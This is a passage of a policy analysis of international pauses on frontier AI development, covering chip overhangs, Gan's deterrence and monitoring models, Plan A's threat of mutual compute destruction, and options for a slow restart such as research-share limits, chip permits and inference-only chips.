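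Automated AI research could make the capability jump at restart larger. If existing models could do much of the research, and governments restricted only the training of new ones, algorithms might improve faster than before the pause. Companies could use spare chips to run more copies of those models. The chips would then add to the overhang both through the algorithms they helped to find and as hardware for the next training run.

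Gan's equation also gives a rough estimate of how a software overhang would affect research speed. If better algorithms cut the computing power each experiment needs to a third, researchers could run three times as many experiments, and at an elasticity of 0.5 research would go about 1.7 times as fast. Some discoveries would help much less, because a way to train a huge model with less computing power does not necessarily reduce the computing power that small experiments need.

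### A sudden jump or faster progress

A sudden jump in capability after a pause calls for different precautions than a fast catch-up does. In a jump, the first new models are much more capable than the last ones before the pause, so researchers have no intermediate models to study. A fast catch-up still produces those models but leaves researchers less time to study each one.

In Gan's model, capability is the same on the day after the pause as on the day before, and then catches up by rising faster. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, capability also jumps at restart, because a larger training run immediately produces a better AI system.

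On the first day after a pause, developers could run more copies of their existing models and start more experiments, but a new frontier model takes months to train. In *AI 2027*, for example, a fictional company takes 150 days to train one of its models. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, a developer could finish the same run in about 71 days with 2.1 times as many chips, or in about 30 days with 5.1 times as many. Training a larger model might still take 150 days. The developer would then need time to test the model before release.

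A developer could shorten the wait by training several models at once, including small ones that it finished quickly. The small models would give researchers an early warning of what the largest could do. Developers could also make the jump more gradual by training models of intermediate size first, but competition would give them a reason to start with the largest run they could manage.

The type of pause affects how many chips are free for training on the first day after it ends. After a use pause, most chips would be idle, and developers could assign them all to training if they had enough power and buildings. After a training pause, the same chips would be serving customers. Developers would have to cut those services to train on them, so they would probably move only some of the chips at first.

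Training data could also limit the gain. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same collection of text, and in the study the benefit of extra computing power leveled off for the largest models. Correcting for this mismatch between model size and data made the curve straighter, which suggests that data was part of the cause. A developer that ended a pause with five times the chips but no more good data might gain less than the table's estimates.

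Some research steps also have to happen one after another. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that if an attempt takes a week to produce a result, no amount of computing power will produce it sooner. Another reader expects retraining to be the slow step, because AI systems might generate ideas 100 times faster than people, but under present methods they acquire deep new skills only when developers train the next model.

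A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a fraction q of the work cannot go any faster and extra chips make the rest s times as fast, the whole goes

1 ÷ (q + (1 − q)/s)

times as fast. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a tenth of the work in a year-long intelligence explosion cannot go faster. Davidson's 25-fold speed-up for 2033 then falls to about 7-fold, and his 600-fold speed-up for 2040 falls to about 10-fold. The explosion would take about 50 days in the first case and 37 in the second, instead of two weeks and less than a day.

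The same limit would barely reduce the speed-up after a short pause. If extra chips doubled the speed of 90 percent of the work, all the work together would go about 1.8 times as fast. Serial work is therefore a strong reason to doubt Davidson's most extreme figures, but not the smaller speed-ups in the tables. AI might also find ways to avoid some of the delays, as the first reader concedes, although it would need time to discover which shortcuts worked.

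### When faster catch-up raises risk

Gan's model gives a surprising answer to the overhang argument. In some cases, the extra chips make a pause safer.

Gan divides the danger into "state hazard", the danger of each month in which a model of a given capability is in use, and "step hazard", the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether the company takes it quickly or slowly, so a faster company faces the same total step hazard but spends fewer months exposed to each dangerous model along the way.

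A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period reduces risk even if researchers learn nothing about safety during it. The world spends an extra year with the current model, which adds some risk, but the company then moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels. Because the current model is fairly safe, the added risk is smaller than the reduction. In Gan's scenario, where the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent, the pause lowers it by 4.7 percentage points.

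A later pause holds a more dangerous model in place. A pause that begins 12.8 months into the 18-month takeoff period leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged, and any later pause raises it. A pause that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points. If the takeoff period is 36 months, pauses that begin after month 30 raise the probability. In both versions of the scenario, pausing at the last moment is the worst choice if researchers would learn nothing from the pause.

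If factories stopped making chips during the early pause, the company would return to its old pace and the saving would disappear, leaving only the extra year of exposure. Gan's figures imply that a pause without safety research would then be slightly harmful, raising the probability by about 0.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7.

That conclusion assumes that speed itself is harmless, and people who worry about an overhang disagree. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if step hazard rose more than in proportion to speed.

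The answer changes if doubling the speed of an advance also doubles its danger. With everything else in Gan's scenario unchanged, the early pause then raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points if computing power keeps growing, compared with 0.7 if production stops, so halting production becomes the safer choice. Nobody has measured how the danger of AI development varies with its speed, so it is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth.

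What researchers learn during a pause could matter far more than either effect. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 20 percent, even though the company catches up quickly afterward. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chance still falls by about 21 percentage points. But Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guess about how much strict safety rules would reduce risk, so governments cannot use these figures to determine how much a real pause would help.

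When catch-up is fast, researchers lose time with the more capable models. By the measure used earlier, D − U, they lose 18 − 11.2, or about 6.8 months, in Gan's scenario, in exchange for a 12-month pause. The exchange is worthwhile if they learn at least 57 percent as much in a month with the model available during the pause as in a month with the models that follow. If weaker models teach them little, as Belrose believes, the pause leaves them worse off. If chip production were halted, U would return to 18 and they would lose none of that time.

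Davidson argues that the harm from a faster intelligence explosion also depends on what would have happened without a pause. If an explosion was coming anyway and was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could not make matters much worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the chips accumulated under Plan A could cause one.

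## Whether a growing stock of chips makes a pause break down

Davidson's figures describe what could follow if an agreement collapsed after years of chip production. The growing stock might also help cause the collapse. With more chips, a country that secretly resumed development would overtake its rival sooner, and the rival would have less time to notice and respond.

### The shrinking response window

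Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model of the last section to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while safety research continues. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances at

speed = own research + δ × gap,

where the gap is the difference in capability and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by copying the leader's methods. Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent, so copying at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Copying fades as the gap closes, which is why the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

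Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to act after the follower secretly resumes development. The window shrinks even while both countries obey the agreement. Computing power quadruples every year, as in the one-company model, and each quadrupling doubles the speed of the follower's own research. A secret project that starts in month 12 of the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts in month 24 catches up in 5.74 months. The visible gap between the two countries is the same at each of these starting points.

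An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret project, the leader can respond in time to one that began on the first day of the pause, but not to one that began a year later.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Each government in the model compares four outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
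|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

Let m be the rate at which monitoring discovers a secret project, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and both race. Cheating does not pay if

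3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least

0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. By month 24, the countries could still deter each other from cheating, but the monitoring required would cost 1.8 and leave each country with 0.7. Neither would want to pay for it, because each would get more from racing.

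"Deterrence" here requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. By the same equations, a government that insisted on a 50 percent chance would find the monitoring too expensive on the first day.

Gan also varies the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
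| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Verified safety research helps because it makes a pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. In this test it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, and a response window of 5.4 months is then long enough. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation lasts throughout the period when cheating could succeed. That period ends at month 31.8, after which a secret project could not catch up before the pause ended.

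### How much depends on assumptions

The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them. The growth in computing power, the elasticity and the 18-month takeoff period are judgments carried over from the one-company model. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up come from the AI Futures Project, and the rate of copying follows from them. The model fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end in month 12.4.

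The dates depend heavily on the risks. A race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in the main example, but 80 percent in the takeoff model itself. With the model's own figures, the leader would at first rather wait than restart the race, so the follower would have nothing to fear. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. If the catastrophe risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25 percent instead of 75, a pause is worth so little to either country that cooperation ends almost immediately.

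In the model, a country also loses if it is overtaken, even temporarily. A follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader. But if the leader did nothing until the pause ended on schedule in month 36, it would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6. The shrinking window matters only if a country could do something decisive with a short lead, such as coerce others militarily or economically.

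In the model, the follower benefits from all the growth in its computing power, but a secret project confined to chips hidden before the agreement would gain nothing from chips made later. The model therefore fits a country that misuses its declared data centers or keeps smuggling new chips. Inspectors who could reliably track and check every new chip would delay the pause's breakdown even without a limit on production.

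### What slower production would do to the clock

Gan proves that the window must eventually shrink to nothing as long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing. If that capacity stops growing, the pressure on the agreement also stops growing. The next table applies the follower's equation to the four production paths used earlier. The top row is from Gan, and the others are approximate calculations that assume fourfold yearly growth before the pause.

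| What factories do | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Output stays at the last year's level | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Output falls to half that level | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Production stops | 15.1 | 15.1 |

The starting figures differ because slower production would also slow a secret project after it began. With output held level, the catch-up time would take roughly 17 years to fall to 6.9 months. As far as chips are concerned, a cap on output would protect the agreement nearly as well as closing the factories. Slower growth would also help. If computing power had been growing 2.25-fold a year, as Dean forecast, and kept doing so, the catch-up time would reach 6.9 months around month 30 instead of month 18.9.

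Better algorithms could undo much of this. The model holds algorithms fixed during a pause, but a secret project could use any improvements researchers had found in the meantime. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson warns that a country breaking the agreement could apply the banned methods almost at once. If the computation needed for an experiment fell threefold a year, a secret project with a frozen stock of chips would speed up nearly as fast as one in Gan's main example. A production halt would keep a secret project from speeding up only if it also slowed research on algorithms, or if governments restricted that research separately.

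### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets the chip stock grow but tries to remove the temptation to use it to race. Each country could destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement. If the agreement failed, both would lose those chips and be back roughly where they started. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Plan A goes further because countries would agree in advance to make their own data centers easy to destroy.

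Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would do this in two ways. The first is the control software already mentioned, which would make each country's new chips depend on regular codes from the other. The second, in case somebody found a way around the codes, is to build each country's new data centers within the other's reach. The United States would build in a country such as Mongolia, and China in a country such as Canada. If Chinese troops moved in, he expects the Americans inside would wreck the chips before they were captured. The loss would be enormous, but he thinks it would be less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at data centers outside Washington.

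The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo thinks money, access to information about the data centers, or part ownership could persuade some of them. The hosts would also be able to physically destroy the chips, and he expects hard bargaining over who should have that power.

Davidson argues that a country that lost its data centers but kept its fabs could quickly build more data centers, and that robots could replace lost fabs. Plan A therefore puts fabs and robots in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy. As chip production continues, carrying out this threat would do more and more economic damage, because more of the economy would depend on the chips. Destroying fabs would also cut off the supply of phone and computer processors, unless some plants lay outside the zones.

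### Whether destruction could come in time

Davidson doubts that a country could detect a violation and act on it fast enough. He estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2040 could take less than a day. Even a country caught halfway through could copy its new model and research results to a safe place before it lost its data centers, then start the next race with a lead. Cheaters might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, so he proposes making AI systems everywhere refuse such work.

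Under Kokotajlo's proposal, research data centers would publish logs of their activity in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm without waiting for an inspector's monthly visit. That should work well against a company that takes a risk openly, but less well against a government that has learned to falsify the logs.

However, Davidson's timetable may be too short. Allowing for research that cannot be sped up, as discussed earlier, lengthens it to about five weeks, and a delay of two or three days would then be serious but perhaps not fatal.

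Even if cheating is detected quickly, the response could fail. The cheating country might have secretly disabled the codes, or might fly in troops to defend its data centers. Davidson suggests keeping the cheating country's forces away from the host country. A third major AI power would make enforcement harder. If Europe's data centers were split between sites near the United States and sites near China, neither the United States nor China could destroy all of them alone, and the United States would have to trust China to do its part. China and Europe could also cheat together.

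### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether countries would be willing to punish a cheater. The fear of retaliation, which keeps countries from attacking each other in nuclear deterrence, could here keep them from enforcing the agreement. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centers in response, China would lose its own data centers, along with the factories and robots that much of its economy depended on. A new president might also care less about the danger of AI than the one who signed the agreement, and a few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheater to win.

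Kokotajlo replies that the cost is supposed to be huge. He says a country should destroy computing power only to prevent something even worse, and should answer smaller offenses with tariffs and other ordinary pressure. He accepts that governments might sometimes be "too chicken" to act. For example, an American company might claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries might let it proceed because they think it will probably be fine, even though they are not convinced. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had years to examine the evidence and the remaining risk would look fairly low.

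That reply addresses violations whose full danger is apparent. Kokotajlo mainly fears that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, which the threat of destruction doesn't prevent. After such a mistake, a larger stock of chips leaves less time to correct it.

Gan's payoffs give a rough estimate of how much the threat could add. Suppose destruction leaves both countries with the same payoff, below the 1.0 they would get from racing. A lower payoff deters cheating more, so the countries need less monitoring. But if it falls below 0.6, the victim would rather wait than retaliate, and the threat is not credible. At 0.6, the countries need a response window of about 5.6 months instead of 6.9, and cooperation lasts until about month 24 instead of month 18.9. The threat could add more if the punisher lost much less than the cheat.

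Davidson suggests getting around human reluctance by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without any person's approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone had checked it.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would also be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that adopted Davidson's freeze on new data centers, which would avoid the problem. He prefers more chips partly because safe methods may be inefficient. If a safer kind of model needed ten times the computing power, a growing stock of chips could supply it after a year or two, but with a frozen stock the work would have to go ten times more slowly.

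### What would count as a violation

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the agreement is only half finished because it explains how countries could destroy each other's computing power but has no procedure for deciding what they may use that power for. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company develops AI that can keep learning on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute rules are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Any tie-breaking rule that either the United States or China liked would probably be unacceptable to the other.

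One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and believed that even openness plus the threat of destruction would be better than the current situation. The critic replied that governments might never agree to this, because they would be accepting a definite danger, a rival able to cripple their economy, in return for protection against an uncertain one. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival could destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage, and an unstable leader might do so for no good reason.

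The critic adds that radar can detect incoming missiles, but an intelligence explosion might be visible only to experts, who would probably disagree about what they saw. This makes it harder for a country to justify destruction when it is needed, and easier to use a doubtful warning as an excuse.

Buterin, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, views the threat more favorably because one of a few powers could start a "global compute winter", but none could exempt itself. He made his own pause button all-or-nothing for the same reason.

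MIRI's proposed agreement has more steps between a protest and destruction. Members would respond to a prohibited project with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then by seizing or disabling its hardware. But MIRI acknowledges that a country might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other members with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and join the race. Limiting total chip production would give them more time to choose a different response.

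### Who would hold the chips

Under Plan A, countries could keep an amount of computing power equal to what they had before the agreement in "cold storage", where the threat of destruction would not reach it. Davidson gives the division of this reserve and of the active stock in 2040:

| Share of computing power | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage, at pre-agreement levels | 80% | 8% | 12% |
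| Active chips in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

In 2040 China would have more than half as much active computing power as the United States. If both countries' active chips were destroyed, China would have a tenth as much as the United States, and the rest of the world would fall from well above the American level to less than a sixth of it. China would therefore have a strong reason not to retaliate against American cheating, while the United States would improve its relative position by destroying everything. The critic's worry about a country that depends less on chips is a reason to expect the opposite, since China might be better able to live without them.

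If the reserve were also divided 35/20/45, destruction would leave relative computing power unchanged. The United States would then have to give up most of its present advantage before it knew whether the agreement would last. Under either division, destruction would not fully restore that advantage. Davidson notes that China would keep the algorithms Plan A had made public, and probably its improved chip technology.

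The division of computing power also matters before any breakdown, because Gan finds that similar rivals have less time to respond to each other. By Gan's formula, a follower that is six months behind and relies only on its own research needs about 11 months to catch up if it has a tenth of the leader's computing power, as in the pre-agreement division. At the 2040 ratio of 20 to 35, it needs under 6 months, which is less than the 6.9 months that cooperation requires in the main example. Both catch-up times again assume that computing power grows fourfold a year.

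Plan A would also bring several countries to the same level of capability before its five-year pause began. A country that cheated would then take the lead immediately, so the response window depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of progress at full speed, Gan finds that cooperation lasts until month 12.4 when the chip stock quadruples each year. Plan A projects much slower growth during its pause. At the fast end of its range, where the stock doubles each year, the same formula gives about 22 months of cooperation. Cooperation would last the full 60 months only at the slow end, where the stock grows by about a quarter each year.

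## Ways to restart without a jump

The catch-up speeds calculated so far assume that developers could use all their chips as soon as a pause ended. In a discussion of MIRI's agreement, one supporter argued that governments could prevent this, because an authority strong enough to keep AI development paused could also make it resume slowly. The same inspectors would then enforce a looser rule during the restart.

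A defender of Plan A replied that agreements of this kind often break down in war games. A slow restart depends on the authority surviving long enough to supervise it. A pause could instead end because a government withdrew, or because inspectors had lost track of so many chips that nobody trusted the agreement. In Gan's main example, the two countries stop being willing to pay for adequate monitoring after about 19 months.

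Companies probably wouldn't slow down voluntarily after such a collapse. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers with better models. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. After a disorderly end, the pace of AI development would depend mostly on how many chips existed, whether they were still locked, and which rules individual countries kept for their own companies.

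### Following the old path a year late

Gan describes how a company could restart without catching up at all. Before the pause, the company in Gan's scenario uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. During a 12-month pause its computing power quadruples. To do the same amount of capability research as before, it needs a share x such that

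x × 4 = 0.5,

which gives x = 0.125, or one eighth. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, one eighth remains the right share for the whole takeoff period. The company then reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late, and its first training run after the pause need be no larger than the one it would have started a year earlier.

The other seven eighths are free for other work. The table sets the company's computing power before the pause at 1.

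| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Restart with the old shares | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Slow restart, spare chips for customers | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.30 |
| Slow restart, spare chips for safety research | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0 |

Gan estimates the effects of each slow restart, assuming the company also used all its chips for safety research during the pause. If the spare chips serve customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 9 percent, and customers lose 4.7 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the spare chips go to safety research, the chance falls to 2 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of that value and get nothing for the first two and a half years. These risk figures depend on Gan's guess about how productive safety research is, but the calculation of the one-eighth share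 does not.

The share of its computing power that a company could use for capability research without exceeding its old pace depends on chip production during the pause. If factories had held output at the level of the last year before the pause, the company would have 1.75 times its old computing power and could use 29 percent of it for capability research. If production had stopped, it could go back to using half. Better algorithms would lower the share. If they cut the computing power needed for each experiment to a third, a company with four times as many chips as before would have to limit capability research to about 4 percent.

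A company that followed this path would do research half as fast as it could by returning to its old shares. It would also lose its lead if its rivals had never paused, since they would need only about a year to catch up. A slow restart therefore needs a rule that binds every leading developer.

### Limits on the share used for research

Such a rule could set minimum shares for other uses. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed starting with a temporary pause in which companies used all their computing power to serve customers. Training would then resume under a rule that, for example, reserved at least 70 percent of computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as devoting another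 5 percent of computing power to capability research would.

The proposal is for American regulation, not for the end of a long international pause, but Gan's equation gives a rough idea of how the proposal's percentages would work after such a pause. The table keeps the 12-month pause and 18-month takeoff period from Gan's scenario.

| Share for capability research at restart | Research speed compared with the old path | Length of takeoff period (months) |
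|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 12.5% | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| 10% (5% plus the gains from safety research) | 0.9 | 19.3 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 23.5 |

After one year, the limit would hold research slightly below its old pace. After a two-year pause with the same growth, the company would have 16 times its original chips, and 5 percent of them would be 1.6 times as many as it used for research before. A fixed percentage becomes looser as the stock grows. A limit set in H100-equivalents would avoid this, though regulators would still have to lower it as algorithms improved.

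A company under a percentage limit could also speed up its research by buying more chips. Gan notes this weakness but doesn't estimate its size. Under the 70/25/5 rule, a company that wanted 1,000 more chips for capability research would have to buy 20,000 and find customers for 14,000 of them. That is expensive, but a company with growing sales might want most of those chips anyway. Percentage limits could therefore increase demand for AI chips and leave more of them available to anyone who later broke the rules.

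Auditors would need to see what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them. The AI Futures Project would give them access similar to an employee's and have them check that work labeled as serving customers was for outside customers. Otherwise a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and buy the data back. The group would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. It also warns that companies could generate data during the pause and save it for later, which would make the first models after the restart stronger than their research share implied.

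Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so the group would require companies to publish the code and results, with some exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then also help its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project described verified disclosure of how companies allocate their computing power as a promising first step.

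Auditors would also have to check chip use continuously, or at least over periods much shorter than a training run. If a company only had to meet a 12.5 percent limit on capability research on average over a year, it could put every chip into that research for six weeks and none for the rest of the year. For those six weeks it would have eight times the research computing power that the limit was meant to allow.

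The limits would also have to cover more than the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a new developer could rent some of the remainder.

In the United States, the president would be a major obstacle. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing AI development and to any binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for share limits, supporters would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that the government could not act without Congress, because no existing statute mentions allocating computing power.

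Some researchers who take the risk seriously also have doubts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would use incentives to move computing power away from risky research, but only after automated AI research had crossed a danger threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the harm, partly because officials could misuse a new regulator to concentrate power in a few companies.

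If an international agreement collapses, a country can still keep share limits on its own companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans' work. It expects limits on American companies' computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to copy. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most. That might be enough to prevent the most abrupt restart, but only if the American lead had survived the pause.

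### Permits that release chips in steps

After a use pause, governments could instead control how many chips companies switched back on. If the stock was growing 2.25-fold a year before a two-year pause, governments could first let companies run as much computing power as they had on the day the pause began. Raising that limit by 7 percent each month would then restore the old growth rate.

How long it takes to release the whole reserve depends on chip output during and after the pause. If output stayed at the level of the year before the pause, permits would cover the whole stock about 15 months after the restart. If output grew 2.25-fold a year throughout, permits would never catch up. The stock would always be about five times what companies could legally run, so four-fifths of the world's AI chips would stay locked. Even if governments let permitted computing power grow fourfold a year,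 clearing that backlog would take almost three years.

These permits would limit how much computing power companies had, but not how they used it. A company that got back its old number of chips could assign all of them to capability research, up from half before the pause, and its research would then go about 1.4 times as fast as before. Governments would also need to limit the share of computing power used for capability research, or issue separate permits for training.

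Inspectors would have to know where every stored chip was and whether it was running. Buterin's weekly signatures would make that easier, but they unlock every device at once. Issuing different signatures for different batches would allow a gradual release but would give up the equal treatment he wanted. Governments could preserve some of that equality by choosing the batches by lottery.

A cruder option is to limit electricity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. Buildings and power lines are easy to see, so a yearly allowance of gigawatts could serve as a permit. But companies could fill existing sites with more efficient chips. At the rate of improvement Dean forecast, the same number of gigawatts could support about 50 percent more computing power after two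 years.

The owners of locked chips would have good reason to resist a slow release. If an accelerator loses all its value in three years, as Dean and Patel expect, one made just before a two-year pause would be worth a third of its original price at restart and nothing a year later. Governments would also argue over whose chips were released first.

Whether permits would survive a collapse depends on whether chips stop or keep running by default. A chip that needs a new code every week would stop once the bodies that issue the codes stopped working, while a chip with only a kill switch would keep running unless somebody triggered it. Astral Codex Ten says the cryptographic controls for Plan A might not be ready in time, in which case governments would rely on cruder kill switches at first. If the only barrier was a seal on a warehouse door, the owner's government could break it the same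 day. Even good codes might only delay a government that had the chips and time to work on them.

### Letting factories replace only retired chips

Governments could avoid building a reserve by allowing factories to make only enough accelerators to replace those that go out of service. This rule would nearly halt production at first, because most of the stock is so new that few chips would need replacing. The next table assumes a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, earlier growth of 2.25-fold a year, and chips that last exactly five years.

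| Year of pause | Retirements (million H100-equivalents) | Permitted output compared with the year before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 44% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 100% |

Chipmakers would lose more than 90 percent of their AI output during a two-year pause and would probably fight the rule almost as hard as a full ban. Unlike a ban, the rule would keep some packaging and HBM lines running, so at least some workers would stay in practice. In a five-year pause, manufacturers would have to cut production and then fully restore it within about three years, so they would need to preserve far more capacity than they used at first. Companies could reduce the drop in production by scrapping old chips early and replacing them with new ones that used less electricity.

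Inspectors would have to count both new chips and retired ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because the plants are so large and complex. To count retired chips, governments could require a buyer to hand in an old chip before receiving its replacement. They would first need a record of which chips worked when the pause began. Otherwise, owners could turn in chips that had failed long before the pause.

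If the agreement collapsed, this rule would still have prevented most of the hardware overhang. Developers would start racing again with the chips they had before the pause, and factories would need about four months to turn extra wafers into accelerators. But the rule would not prevent gains from better algorithms, and developers could immediately move chips from serving customers to research.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter version called a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips restrict some of the operations that training requires. Some could have a single approved model built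 into the circuits. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group write that governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available, so that nobody could use the old ones in a renewed race.

The group has a pause of about ten years in mind. A shorter pause would suit the plan less well because more of the old chips could still be working when it ended. According to the retirement figures, 93 percent would still work after two years unless governments removed them early, but nearly all would be gone after five. Governments could then control the restart by deciding how many training-capable chips factories made. Chip production is much easier to inspect than how companies use the chips they already have. A country that broke the agreement would have to manufacture a new fleet before it could train a frontier model.

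Customers could keep using AI and chipmakers would still have a product to sell, so this version might meet less resistance from industry than a replacement limit. But the number of inference-only chips could grow without limit. If existing models were good at AI research, those chips could run huge numbers of copies to search for better algorithms, so governments would still need rules on that research.
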